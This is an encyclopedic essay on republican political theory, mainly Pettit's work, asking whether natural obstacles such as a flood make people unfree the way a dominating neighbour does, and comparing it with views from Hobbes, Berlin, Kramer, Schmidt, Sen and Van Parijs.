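# Unfreedom imposed by agents and natural limits on choice in republican political theory

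## What republicans mean by freedom, interference and domination

In political philosophy, republicanism is the theory that a person is free when she does not live at the mercy of somebody else's will. Roman writers such as Cicero held a version of it, Machiavelli and the English republicans of the seventeenth century revived it, and it influenced the American and French revolutions. Since the 1990s, the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have developed a modern version, often called neo-republicanism, as a rival to the more familiar liberal idea that being free means being left alone.

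Suppose a woman wants to cross a river. In spring a flood stops her. In summer the water is low, but a hostile neighbour stands at the ford with a gun. She stays on her own bank in both seasons, yet republicans say that only the neighbour makes her unfree. A superintelligence (a system far more capable than humans) might obstruct people on a huge scale while giving their interests no weight, and it is unclear whether it would be more like the neighbour or the flood.

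### Three ideas of a free choice

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts from single choices, and defines a choice as a set of mutually exclusive options that together cover everything the person could do in the situation. Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture on liberty set the terms for most later debate, pictured the options as doors. Pettit uses this picture to distinguish three views of when a choice is free. For Thomas Hobbes, it is enough that the door you push on opens. Berlin requires all the doors to be open, including the ones you would never try. Pettit also requires that nobody be able to shut a door at will.

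The picture is based on three yes-or-no questions about the hindrance that makes a choice unfree. Their answers combine into eight possible theories, but only these have had many followers.

| Freedom as | Must the hindrance give another agent control? | Must it block an option outright? | Must it affect the option the person prefers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-frustration (Hobbes) | No | Yes | Yes |
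| Non-interference (Berlin) | No, but some agent must impose it | No | No |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | Yes | No | No |

In "Of the Liberty of Subjects", chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes writes that a free man is one who, in the things he has the strength and wit to do, is "not hindred to doe what he has a will to". The problem is that if I am unfree only when something blocks what I want, I can free myself by wanting something else. Berlin objects that a prisoner who longs to get out could then become free without leaving his cell, by teaching himself to enjoy prison life. But that would not free him, so the locked door must count against his freedom whether or not he wishes to go through it.

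The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the same argument with a contented slave, who can satisfy every desire she has, and draws the usual conclusion that freedom means that nothing prevents you from doing whatever you *might* desire to do. Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Berlin found absurd, and ascetics and Stoics taught that a person gains freedom by wanting less. But people often lose their desires because somebody has made those desires hopeless or has brainwashed them, and a theory is mistaken if it implies that a jailer who does this to a prisoner makes the prisoner freer. Pettit calls the objection devastating, and it is hard to see how a defender of Hobbes could answer it without dropping the reference to what the person wants.

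Hobbes also holds that only outright prevention takes away freedom. On his account, a man who pays a debt because he fears prison acts freely, since nobody stopped him from keeping the money. Pettit thinks this misdescribes threats. A penalty replaces one option with another. The debtor could once keep the money, and now he can only keep the money and go to jail, which is a different option unless he doesn't mind jail. Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and Hillel Steiner agree with Hobbes that only prevention takes away freedom, but they reply that the threat does prevent something, since the debtor can no longer keep his money *and* stay out of jail. His overall freedom has therefore shrunk. In ordinary cases of threat, then, these three and Pettit agree that the debtor has lost freedom but differ over how to count the loss.

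Berlin and Pettit disagree about whether a person is fully free when every door is open to her but a doorkeeper may close any of them at his discretion. On Berlin's definition, the doorkeeper does not affect her freedom until he closes a door. Pettit says she already depends on the doorkeeper's will, even if he never closes one, because she can go where she likes only as long as he lets her.

The standard illustration comes from Roman slavery. The Romans called a slave's owner *dominus* and the relation between the two *dominatio*, and they thought that this relation made the slave unfree however gentle the owner was. A kindly master might let his slave come and go, never beat him and never give him an order. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave has a great deal of freedom for as long as the kindness lasts. Republicans reject that conclusion. The slave does as he wishes only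 because his master is willing to let him, and he would have nothing to appeal to if the master's mood changed. Republicans therefore think the master's power matters even when he doesn't use it, because his will is finally in charge even when the slave wants the same thing.

Pettit also uses cases closer to everyday life. In one, an employer can fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. Another comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As a Prospect review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom* retells it, Torvald has tremendous power over his wife Nora but denies her nothing, and Pettit concludes that she is not free. These cases matter because slavery is so plainly evil on other grounds that a sceptic could attribute our reaction to the kindly master to the word "slave". Many readers will agree with Pettit about Nora even though she is no one's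 property.

Carter and Kramer answer that a theory can explain the lucky slave's position without referring to a doorkeeper. The slave would suffer interference if he stopped behaving submissively, so there are things he cannot do even now, such as being insolent and going unpunished. This explains his position well if the master's indulgence depends on good behaviour, but less well if the master is so fond of him that no insolence would provoke punishment. Republicans hold that even then the slave is unfree, since the master still owns him and can stop being fond of him. Berlin's own argument seems to support them. As Pettit has argued against Berlin, if a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to love his cell, it would be strange if he could do it by charming the guard into leaving the door unlocked. Berlin may have been close to the republican view himself. Pettit points to a passage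 where Berlin asks for room in which he is "legally accountable to no one" for his movements, and he would lack that room if he were accountable to a doorkeeper, even one who never intervened.

### Interference, arbitrary power and domination

Most later discussion starts from the definition of domination that Pettit gave in *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is able to make.

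Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, lists the ways to interfere in a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The neighbour at the ford could tear out the stepping stones, or leave them and charge a toll, which replaces crossing with crossing at a price. He could also tell the woman, falsely, that the current is deadly today, or credibly threaten to do any of these things. If he offered to pay her to stay at home, he would not be interfering, because she could turn the money down and still have all her old options. But Pettit treats an offer she could not refuse, even a generous one, like a penalty.

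The neighbour interferes only if he acts knowingly, or at least culpably. If his cattle wander off and break the stepping stones through no fault of his, he has not interfered with anyone, although the woman is just as stuck. Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, is among those who reject this condition. The definition does not require interference to be wrong, though. If the neighbour bars the ford because the woman is on her way to burn down a barn, he still interferes, but he is right to do so. Pettit wants to separate the question of whether someone has been hindered from the question of whether the hindrance was justified.

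Pettit also wants the word "arbitrary", which causes more confusion than any other in this literature, to describe a power without judging how its holder uses it. He calls power arbitrary when nothing of the right sort checks it, whereas in everyday English an arbitrary decision is a bad one. He therefore distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, and says that critics who confuse the two wrongly take the republican definition of freedom to be value-laden.

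Republicans have disagreed about what sort of check on power is needed, and Pettit has changed his own view. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes the positions. For Frank Lovett, power is arbitrary when it is unconstrained. In Pettit's early work, it is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people under it. In his later work, it is arbitrary when those people do not control it. These readings give different results if, for example, a country keeps slavery but passes a strict, court-enforced code telling masters exactly what they may and may not do. On Lovett's reading, the code makes the master's power less arbitrary simply by binding him. On Pettit's early reading, it does so only if it forces the master to serve the slave's interests. On his later reading, the power is no less arbitrary until the slave has some control over it. The later reading seems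 to fit best with the idea that started the inquiry, that freedom depends on whose will is in charge.

Control also explains why some hindrances do not reduce freedom. Suppose a smoker has told a friend to hide her cigarettes on weekdays and can call off the arrangement whenever she chooses. The friend makes it harder for the smoker to smoke, but has no arbitrary power over her because she controls the arrangement.

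The last condition, about "certain choices", means that a person can be dominated in some choices and not in others. An employer may dominate a worker in her political speech but not in her religion. Pettit also describes several ways in which domination varies in strength. The dominating agent may find interference more or less agreeable. Its power may rest on a lucky opportunity, like a mugger's, or on a lasting advantage of strength or law. It may be able to remove an option altogether or only to attach a small penalty to it, and doing so may be more or less difficult and dangerous. These differences of degree answer William Paley's 1785 complaint that republican freedom is all or nothing.

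Domination also requires the agent to know that they can interfere. A man who owns the only bridge for miles without realising that it is his has, in Pettit's terms, the material means of interfering but no power of interference, so he dominates nobody. The person under the power need not know about it. Someone who finds out years later that a relative could have cut off her income at any time learns that she was less free than she thought.

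### Free choices and free persons

Republicans judge a person's freedom by whether she is open to interference in her basic liberties, which are the choices she needs in order to live well in her particular society. They limit the test to these choices because almost everyone is open to somebody's interference in some choice or other, and few people would be free if that were enough to make them unfree. Pettit's examples of basic liberties include speech, association, religion, moving house, changing jobs, and owning and trading property. The list changes with culture and technology, and a Roman citizen's list would look strange today. It also leaves out any liberty that follows from one already on it. For example, freedom of speech includes the freedom to say that the mayor is a fool, so the law need not mention that separately.

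A basic liberty has to be one that everyone can exercise at the same time and still enjoy when everyone does. Driving on whichever side of the road you like fails the first test. Addressing an assembly whenever you like fails the second, since nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else was speaking too. Laws and norms have to define versions that pass both tests, such as driving by the rules of the road or speaking by the rules of debate.

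A free person, then, has enough of these choices, and enough protection in making them, equally with her fellow citizens. Pettit judges what counts as enough by what he calls the eyeball test. People have adequate protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from anyone's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason to fear or defer, not on how they act, because a timid person may cringe before people who have no power over her, and a brave slave may stare his master down, and neither fact changes who is free. The test is vague, as Pettit more or less admits when he calls it an intuitive criterion that will do in practice. It does rule out measuring a person's freedom by adding up her free choices, which would make nearly every citizen free to a different degree and so lose the traditional idea that free persons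 are *equally* free.

The freedom of a choice can therefore differ from the freedom of a person. A rich neighbour may be able to attach a small penalty to one of my choices, which makes that choice slightly less free but leaves me a free person. Pettit even allows that a convict serving a sentence may still count as a free person, provided that he lives under the same system of protection as everyone else. Many readers will find this a stretch, since Berlin used the prisoner to illustrate unfreedom, but the two claims are consistent because a man can keep his status as a free person while being unable to leave his cell. The distinction matters little for the woman at the river, because moving about is a basic liberty. A neighbour who could block her way whenever he pleased, with no law to stop him, would threaten both the freedom of her choice and her freedom as a person.

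### Why the flood is different

Hobbes would have disagreed with the republicans about the flood. He defines liberty as the absence of "externall Impediments of motion" and applies the word to lifeless things as well as people, so water held in by banks lacks liberty if it would otherwise spread. A flooded river is as external to the woman as a wall or a chain, and it takes away her liberty just as they would. Hobbes distinguishes these external impediments from ones inside the body, and says that a man kept in bed by sickness lacks the *power* to get up, not the liberty.

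According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin's question about liberty concerns the area in which a person can act "without interference by other persons", so a flood does not count as interference. Pettit sides with Berlin against Hobbes on this point, but objects that Berlin merely stipulates that human hindrances are the ones that count. Republicans can explain why they count. If a choice is unfree because another agent controls it, then a river cannot make it unfree, because a river controls nobody. In the vocabulary of Pettit's 1997 book, the neighbour compromises the woman's freedom and the flood only conditions it.

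## The republican view that agents take freedom away and nature limits its use

Suppose the woman's river has a footbridge. In one version, a flood washes the bridge away overnight. In another, her neighbour saws through the posts to keep her on her own side. In a third, the neighbour owns the bridge and could pull it down at any time, and no law would stop him, but he leaves it standing and she crosses every day.

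Hobbes would say that the flood and the saw take away the same liberty, and that the woman in the third version has lost nothing. Berlin would say that only the saw makes her unfree. Pettit holds that the neighbour makes her unfree in both of his versions, even the one in which she crosses every day, and that the flood does not make her unfree, even though it strands her. Many people new to this view will think it has the two cases the wrong way round. Pettit has defended it since 1997, but he has changed his description of what the flood does, and he concedes more in his later descriptions than in his first.

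### From conditioning freedom to vitiating it

*Republicanism* (1997) argues that only domination compromises freedom, while natural obstacles condition it by limiting how people can use it. If the shops near someone close, that person can do less with their money but still has the same amount. In the same way, a flood can leave a person with fewer ways to use their freedom without reducing the freedom itself.

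In 2006 Pettit distinguished two kinds of freedom rather than two kinds of damage to freedom. Social freedom is freedom from hindrance by other agents, while outright freedom is freedom from every kind of hindrance, including natural obstacles and a person's own incapacity. This softens the view that nature only limits the use of freedom, because a flood takes away some outright freedom.

*On the People's Terms* (2012) changed the terminology again. It calls a hindrance "invading" if it imposes another's will on a choice, and "vitiating" if it obstructs the choice without imposing another's will.

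| Year | What the flood does | What the neighbour does |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Conditions the woman's freedom | Compromises it |
| 2006 | Reduces only her outright freedom | Reduces her social freedom too |
| 2012 | Vitiates her freedom in the choice | Invades it |
| 2024 | Leaves her no candidate for freedom in the choice | Controls the choice, and so makes it unfree |

Pettit does seem to concede in the 2012 version that natural obstacles reduce freedom of choice. To vitiate something is to spoil it, so the flood now spoils the woman's freedom in the choice, not just her opportunities to use it. The book's opening chapter, *Freedom as non-domination* (Pettit, 2013), supports this reading, since it counts something as an option only if the person can do it and knows that she can. Posting a letter to a friend is an option for me as long as "the world happens to be compliant" and the post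 is running. Crossing is therefore no longer an option for the woman once the bridge has gone, and she cannot be free in a choice she doesn't have. Thick fog might have the same effect, because if it led her to believe wrongly that the bridge had fallen, she would lack the option even though nobody had deceived her.

The handbook chapter explains how this fits with the claim that only agents make people unfree. If natural causes leave someone unable to take one of the options, Pettit writes, she is "not even a candidate" for freedom in that choice, because the question of whether somebody else controls a choice arises only if she could otherwise make it. Just as a man with no children is neither a good nor a bad father, the woman is neither free nor unfree to cross after the flood.

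Pettit presents this as a strength of his theory. He holds that republican freedom has to be effective and not merely formal, which makes it as demanding as freedom on Hobbes's view. This is his answer to the possible objection that a theory which ignores incapacity is too undemanding, since it would count a penniless invalid as free to travel the world as long as nobody stood in his way. Pettit is surprised that Berlin sometimes writes as if a person could be free to do what he is unable to do.

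But this answer leaves Pettit and Hobbes much less to disagree about. Whenever Hobbes says that someone is not free to cross because of a flood, Pettit will agree. If the woman was free to cross on Monday and is not on Tuesday, she has lost a free choice because of the river. For single choices, then, Pettit can no longer claim, as the 1997 wording suggested, that nature limits the use of freedom without taking any of it away. He can still claim that the loss is of a different kind, because only an agent can put her choice under somebody else's control.

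Whether the woman is unfree also depends on how the bridge was lost. If the neighbour saws through the posts, she is just as unable to cross as she is after the flood. If her present inability were enough to stop her being a candidate for freedom, the neighbour would not make her unfree by destroying the bridge completely. The word "otherwise" prevents this, because the test becomes what she could have done if he had left the bridge alone. Two women facing the same gap over the same river may therefore differ in whether they are unfree or merely unable to cross, and they would need to know what happened to the bridge to tell which.

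Suppose that, in the third version, a flood washes away the neighbour's bridge. He no longer controls whether the woman crosses, so the flood has ended his domination in this one choice, yet she is worse off. A person can therefore escape domination in a choice without gaining any freedom in it. Pettit can accept this, since he does not claim that the woman is free after the flood.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, reads the pair of terms from 2012 differently. He takes an invasion to be an obstacle to a specific option, such as a roadblock on the way to the city centre, rather than a general obstacle, such as a fuel shortage that stops me from driving anywhere. But a flood that carries off one bridge is as specific as a roadblock, and a neighbour who drained the fuel tanks of everyone he disliked would be creating a general obstacle on purpose. On Pettit's own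 gloss in the handbook, an invader exercises control over the choice, so the neighbour invades and the flood does not, as republicans want. The two readings probably agree most of the time, because someone who wants to control what I do will usually obstruct particular options.

Even with the concession about choices, republicans could say that a flood spoils a choice but cannot lower anyone's standing as a free person. However, the 2012 book describes that standing as a function of a person's freedom over a common range of choices, secured by common norms and laws. The handbook, too, requires a free person to have enough undominated choices as well as enough protection. If a man too ill to travel, work or speak is not even a candidate for freedom in those choices, it is hard to see how he enjoys non-domination across an adequate range. On a strict reading of the definition, then, illness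 can take away a man's status as a free person.

Pettit would presumably reply as he does about convicts, who he says keep the status as long as they live under the same system of protection as everyone else. But this reply works only if protection is enough for the status, and the definition also requires the person to have the choices.

### Protection against people and protection against nature

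Pettit (2006) offers a reason to treat agents separately from natural obstacles, even if natural obstacles do reduce freedom of some kind.

1. Nothing can shield a person against every obstacle, since everyone is exposed to illness, weather, distance and death.
2. So nobody can have outright freedom as a standing. Outright freedom belongs first to choices, one at a time, when nothing happens to be in the way.
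3. Law and norms can shield people against one another.
4. So social freedom can belong to persons as a standing, which they keep from one choice to the next.
5. We therefore have a reason to single out the obstacles that come from other agents.

However, the argument requires complete protection against nature but only incomplete protection against people. Simpson argues that complete protection against people is impossible too. He imagines a young Dalit, a member of the group once called Untouchables, drawing water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. The young man is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any single attacker, but not several villagers acting together. The villagers have all come to reject the caste system and would not consider attacking him. But Pettit holds that the goodwill of powerful people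 never makes anyone free, and that only an external check on their power can. Nothing external stops these villagers from changing their minds. Only other people could protect the young man, and they could combine against him as well. Simpson concludes that everybody who lives in society is exposed in this way, including kings and generals.

Pettit might reply that domination requires a single agent who can interfere at will, and that villagers with no common plan are not such an agent. This is plausible, but it leaves the young man no better protected.

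Pettit asks only for adequate protection against other people, which seems the sensible standard. But people can also have adequate protection against much of nature. A vaccine protects a woman wherever she goes, whether or not she ever meets the disease, much as the law against assault protects her whether or not anyone wants to hit her. Vaccination has eradicated smallpox, which is more complete protection than any criminal code has given against theft. Flood defences protect only one place, and only against floods up to a certain height, but the protection that police provide is also limited.

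Insurance only pays for a disaster afterwards, which makes it seem less protective. But tort law, under which people can sue those who have wronged them, also pays people after the damage, and Pettit includes it among the protections that help to make people free. If the woman's right to sue her neighbour for the price of a new bridge helps to secure her standing, then a policy that buys her a new bridge after a flood seems to protect her about as well against the river. Unlike insurance, however, the right to sue may also prevent the damage, since the neighbour may leave the bridge alone for fear of a lawsuit.

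Republicans might do better to build on this difference. Laws and norms restrain people by giving them reasons, and they work partly because everyone knows about them. In the handbook, Pettit says that a society should establish its basic liberties as a matter of common awareness, so that each person knows which choices count as basic liberties and knows that others know it too. When the neighbour leaves the bridge alone because he accepts that the woman has a right to cross, his acceptance is part of her standing. A dyke may keep her just as safe from the river, but it gives her no such standing. Laitinen, in *Broader contexts of non-domination*, finds a similar idea in both Pettit and Hegel, for whom relations of recognition between people partly constitute freedom as well as helping to bring it about. If this is right, protection against people can itself be a form of standing, unlike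 protection against nature.

Protection against nature tends to come from other people. If one landowner controls the only dyke, the villagers below it are safe from the river only as long as the landowner chooses to protect them. Republicans can fairly say that a secure right to flood protection is also a standing that people have in relation to one another, because the government or the landowner must respect it.

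These replies preserve the claim that social freedom is special, but the argument no longer depends on how well people can be shielded. Even if engineers could stop every flood and doctors could cure every disease, republicans would still say that people had gained safety from nature, not standing among their neighbours. Republicans would need to explain why that standing matters so much, which the shielding argument does not do.

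The conclusion is also weaker than the claim that only agents can make a person unfree. If social freedom is the kind of freedom that a legal system can give everyone as a status, lawmakers have good reason to pay special attention to the obstacles that people put in one another's way. But floods could still reduce freedom, and Pettit's own terms from 2006 imply that they do, since they count freedom from natural obstacles as part of outright freedom.

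### What is bad about being subject to another's will

Pettit also argues that subjection to another person's will is an evil in its own right, different from merely being unable to do something. He quotes Immanuel Kant, who wrote in notes from the 1760s that people have to bear a "yoke of necessity" in their dependence on external things, but that subjection to another human being's will is harder and more unnatural. He also borrows a line of Rousseau's that Berlin had quoted, that "the nature of things does not madden us" and only ill will does. *Critical notice of On the people's terms* (2013) quotes Pettit's phrase "evil of subjection to another's will" and notes that he is most concerned with subjection in important areas of personal choice.

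Both quotations express a common conviction, but neither gives much of a reason for it. Rousseau's line is about resentment, and as an account of unfreedom it faces Berlin's objection about the prisoner who learns to love his cell. If the neighbour made the woman unfree by maddening her, she could free herself by calming down. The line also covers too few cases, because the neighbour who leaves the bridge standing bears her no ill will.

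It would be better to ask when resentment is justified than when people feel it. Pettit does this in the handbook with what he calls the tough-luck test for governments. Every law will disappoint somebody, but if people share control of the government equally, those who lose out can attribute the law to tough luck rather than to "a will that is hostile or indifferent to their interests". Pettit thus treats an indifferent will, like a hostile one, as something people could justifiably resent. But justified resentment normally implies that somebody has done wrong, and Pettit holds that interference can reduce freedom even when it is right. Resentment may therefore be a good sign that one person is subject to another's will, but it cannot be what makes that subjection a loss of freedom.

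Kant's word "unnatural" suggests that the evil has more to do with status. The philosopher David Estlund (2014) develops this possibility by comparing interference with disease in *On the People's Terms*, a review with the same title as Pettit's book. He points out that being exposed to a deadly disease is bad mostly because the disease itself is bad. He asks why living at the neighbour's mercy is not likewise bad mostly because the neighbour might pull down the bridge. One possible answer is that exposure to a disease is not a relation between people. The neighbour and the woman are supposed to be moral equals, but his power gives them unequal social status even if he never touches the bridge.

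Estlund thinks this may explain part of the difference, but he finds it hard to see why a status that consists in a power to interfere would be troubling unless interference were troubling in itself. Unequal status also sounds like a failure of equality, while republicans need it to be a loss of freedom. The philosopher Niko Kolodny calls standing below another person in a social hierarchy "subordination", and thinks it is the real wrong behind talk of domination. If he is right, Kant and Pettit have noticed something important but misnamed it.

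The reading based on control best fits the rest of Pettit's theory. It covers both the neighbour who saws through the posts and the neighbour who merely could, and it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. But loss of control cannot be the whole explanation, because the flood also takes control away from the woman. After the flood nobody decides whether she crosses, whereas in the third version her neighbour does. Republicans must therefore hold that someone else gaining control of her choice is wrong in a way that her merely losing control is not.

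Pettit briefly considers a complaint that rejects this distinction and holds that any impersonal force that constrains people is objectionable if they have not brought it under their control. He finds a similar thought in Freud's motto for psychoanalysis, "where there was an It, there shall be an I". He calls the complaint quite implausible when applied to society, because it would imply that people ought to regulate unplanned changes in their language, as the Académie française tries to do for French. This is a good reply for language, since most of us do not mind if words change, but it is much less convincing for floods. If a town could build a dyke but does not, and the weather determines which families lose their houses each spring, the townspeople have given up control over something that matters to them, and they could reasonably want it back.

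The argument thus seems to rest on a basic judgement about the third version of the story, and status explains some of its appeal. Readers who think the woman lacks something as long as she depends on her neighbour's permission to cross will accept that subjection is a distinct evil. They can still prefer a kindly owner to a flood, because a distinct evil need not be the greater one, and philosophers dispute separately whether subjection is worse than an equal risk of natural harm. Kant and Rousseau offer little to persuade readers who think she has everything she needs as long as the bridge stands.

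### Why fair laws are more like the flood than the neighbour

If people are unfree because they are subject to an alien will, interference that expresses no such will should not make them unfree. Pettit accepts this, and so since 1997 he has grouped non-arbitrary interference with natural obstacles. In his view, a fair law, like bad weather, conditions people's freedom by limiting how they can use it, but does not compromise it by taking it away.

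Suppose a town whose constitution gives every resident an equal share of control votes to close its bridge at night. A woman who wants to cross at midnight may find the closure as inconvenient as high water over the bridge. But Pettit says, in a passage from his 2012 book that Estlund quotes, that interference does "not impose an alien will" to the extent that the person affected controls the interferer's discretion. If the woman and her fellow residents control the town government, the closure limits her options but does not subject her to anyone else's will.

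Interference that a person has asked for still dominates her if she cannot stop it. A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at her request does not dominate her, because she can call off the arrangement. In a similar case about a drinks cabinet, Simpson points out that a friend who holds on to the key out of irritation, or even out of concern for the drinker's health, does dominate him, although the drinker may wait no longer than if he had asked for the delay.

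By 2024 the comparison with nature had become less exact. In the handbook, Pettit says that an obstacle does not count as a hindrance if it is subject to the person's own will. A flood hinders the woman because it makes her unable to cross. If she fully controlled the night closure, it would not hinder her at all, so it would seem to reduce her freedom less than the flood does.

No single resident fully controls a town, however, let alone a country. Estlund calls this the problem of the wrong controller. In a large democracy, one person's votes, speeches and activism will almost never change what the government does, so she does not control its power over her even if the people as a whole do. Pettit replies that she has no complaint if she shares control equally with everybody else, because she cannot resent having to live with others on equal terms. This may show that the arrangement is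 fair, but the comparison with the flood was not about fairness. If the woman voted against the closure and lost, the rule does seem to come from a will other than her own. *Critical notice of On the people's terms* argues that Pettit can escape this sort of difficulty only by adopting a positive account of liberty, on which people are free because they take part in governing themselves, and that he is committed to rejecting such an account.

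A more direct objection is that coercion takes away freedom of choice even when it dominates nobody. In *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, Beaumont finds a view of this kind in John Stuart Mill and defends it. He argues that a just law that stops a man from dominating his neighbours can make him unfree to dominate them without making him an unfree person. Beaumont keeps the distinction between free choices and free persons but stops comparing non-dominating coercion to natural limits. This seems closer to how most people think. A prisoner who had received a fair trial might agree that he was still a free person in the republican sense, but he would be puzzled to hear that the lock on his cell affected his freedom in the same way as a snowdrift across the road.

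Pettit treats the existence of states as somewhat like a fact of nature. Nobody can live outside the reach of every state, but he denies in the handbook that this alone amounts to domination, because no agent created the worldwide system of states or keeps it in being. It grew out of many independent actions, and Pettit calls it a historical necessity. Estlund, responding to a version of the argument in the 2012 book, imagines a world overrun with gangs. Everyone there will be under some gang's power, and no gang is responsible for that background fact, but we would still want to know what could justify the power of the particular gang that controls us. His example suggests that republicans should be careful about what they treat as natural, since an agent's power over people does not become a natural limit just because no agent arranged the circumstances in which it is held.

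### What republicans think natural limits demand

Floods, illness and other natural limits still reduce people's range of choices and the value of their freedom to them. Republicans therefore think governments should not ignore these limits, and Pettit gives two reasons why a society should address them.

Republicans have two reasons to care about natural limits on choice. The first is that people need the capacity to exercise their basic liberties before anybody can protect them in doing so. A society must therefore try to ensure that a lack of health, resources or information does not block those choices, and must remedy or compensate for the disadvantage where it does. The second is that natural misfortune often exposes people to domination. If a flood strands a woman and her neighbour has the only boat, he can name his price for taking her across. Pettit makes the same point about people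 who are homeless, hungry or in urgent need of medical care, who may have to depend on offers of help, whether charitable or exploitative. He calls such constraints doubly objectionable because they reduce what people can do and make it easier for others to control them. When infirmity, poverty or a sexist norm makes one side's domination of the other almost inevitable, he calls this structural domination, although he holds that the people and organisations on the stronger side still do the dominating.

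These reasons lead him to support a fairly extensive welfare state that would provide social security, basic education and retraining, reliable public information and access to a lawyer. Some republicans, including Pettit, have argued that it should also pay everyone a basic income. He also mentions that a democracy might come to accept that the victims of a natural catastrophe in one place have a claim against the whole community. So in practice, a republican government might well build the same dyke as a government that thought the flood itself made people unfree.

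They might still disagree about how much to spend. Pettit says that people should have enough security to pass the eyeball test, which concerns only the power that people have over one another. A rich man whom a disease has left unable to walk may have good lawyers and nurses on secure contracts. He can then look anyone in the eye, so the test gives the state no reason to do more for him. Yet he cannot move about freely, and freedom of movement is one of the basic liberties that Pettit wants society to keep open to everyone. Only one of the two reasons for helping applies here, and Pettit does not make clear how much a society owes to someone whom nature has disabled without leaving him at anybody's mercy.

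## The opposing view that any obstacle can make a person less free

Many philosophers and economists hold the all-obstacles view, on which an obstacle can make a person unfree whatever its source. They think that being free to walk is simply being able to walk, so a rich man who can no longer walk has lost this freedom whether he fell ill or a mugger broke his spine. Republicans deny that the illness would make him unfree, because he would still be in nobody's power.

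### Freedom as ability

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has done much to spread this view. In his capability approach, people's freedom depends on what they are actually able to do and be. A woman who has every legal right to travel but cannot get out of bed lacks the capability to travel, and so, for Sen, lacks a freedom.

Philippe Van Parijs bases his case for a basic income on a similar idea, which he calls real freedom. As *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) explains, he thinks a free society meets three conditions: it enforces a system of rights, makes each person the owner of herself through that system, and gives each person the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want to do. He reads the last condition to mean that the person with the fewest opportunities should have at least as many as the worst-placed person would have under any other system. Without that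 condition, people have only formal freedom. Illness reduces a person's real freedom by limiting what she can do, even if it leaves her rights untouched.

Van Parijs is an all-obstacles theorist because he counts obstacles to freedom whether nature or other people put them there, though he excludes some obstacles inside a person's own head. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, quotes him as saying that a desire restricts someone's real freedom only if she could not easily get rid of it. An addict's craving might qualify, while a taste for expensive wine might not. Huseynli, who opposes the all-obstacles view, objects that Van Parijs never makes clear what "easily" means.

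Michael Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, offers a definition that fits this view: a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it were she to try. If a bridge is gone, a woman who tries to cross the river by it will fail, whoever or whatever removed it. She will also fail if the bridge is standing but she doesn't know where it is or is too weak to reach it, so on this definition ignorance and physical incompetence also limit her liberty.

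The philosopher Andreas Schmidt refines this definition in *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013), and he returned to the subject in a 2016 article, "Abilities and the Sources of Unfreedom". Even capable people sometimes fail, so he requires only that the person would be likely enough to succeed if she tried. He also requires that she be able to try, because if a device in her brain stopped her from forming the intention to act, it might still be true that she would cross the bridge if she tried. He admits that this added condition explains ability partly in terms of ability, but the definition is clear enough for the cases that matter here.

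### Being unable without being unfree

Schmidt takes the idea that freedom is ability from Matthew Kramer, but neither says that people are unfree to do everything they are unable to do. *On Freedom and Constraints* (Brookes, 2025) quotes Kramer's remark that "not every inability of a person is an unfreedom".

On Kramer's account, a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. She is unfree to do it only if other people's actions prevent her and she would otherwise have been able to do it. If she is unable to do it for any other reason, she is neither free nor unfree to do it. So when a flood destroys the bridge, the woman is neither free nor unfree to cross. The condition that she would otherwise have been able to do it limits what counts as unfreedom. Without it, a prisoner would be unfree to jump to the Moon, because his guards would stop him from going outside to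 try.

Schmidt also holds that a person can be unable to do something without being unfree to do it, although he disagrees with Kramer about which human conduct makes someone unfree. Brookes reports that Ian Carter and Hillel Steiner attribute to Sen and Van Parijs the opposing view that a person is unfree to do anything she cannot do. Garnett accepts this view as well, and says that everyone has infinitely many unfreedoms.

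Kramer and Schmidt therefore accept only part of the all-obstacles view. They agree that a natural obstacle can take a freedom away, but deny that it can make a person unfree without some human involvement. Pettit's recent position is close to theirs, since he too thinks that the flood leaves the woman neither free nor unfree to cross. Huseynli notices the resemblance and classes both Kramer and republicans such as Pettit as holding that a person can be free, unfree or neither.

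Showing that illness takes away the freedom to walk is therefore not enough to establish the full all-obstacles view. Berlin would deny that illness takes away this freedom, but Kramer and the later Pettit would not.

### What freedom is for

The most natural argument for the view starts from the reasons people have to want freedom.

1. Freedom matters because of what it lets people do and be.
2. A natural obstacle can stop a person from doing or being something as completely as a human obstacle can.
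3. Whatever takes away the point of having a freedom takes away the freedom.
4. So a natural obstacle can take away a freedom as completely as a human obstacle can.

Schmidt gives several reasons for valuing freedom that fit the first premise. People's tastes change, so they want options to stay open. John Stuart Mill thought that people need to try out different ways of living to find a good one. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that deciding autonomously involves rejecting alternatives, and nobody can meaningfully reject something she could not have chosen. Being unhindered by other people is not enough to provide any of these benefits. Someone who cannot use her legs can neither try out the life of a climber nor meaningfully reject it, even if nobody would stop her from climbing a mountain.

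Schmidt also uses two cases. In the first, Harry is blind, and his twin brother Henry is very similar but can see. Schmidt thinks Henry has more freedom. In the second, a man lives alone on an island of fifty square metres. If only other people can reduce freedom, this man is perfectly free, although there is almost nothing he can do.

Berlin and John Rawls would resist the third premise by separating liberty from its worth. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls says that poverty, ignorance and a general lack of means make a person's liberty worth less to her but do not restrict it. On this view, Harry and Henry have the same liberty, though Henry can do more with his. The islander also has as much liberty as anyone, but can do very little with it. Pettit held much the same view in 1997, when he said that natural obstacles only condition freedom.

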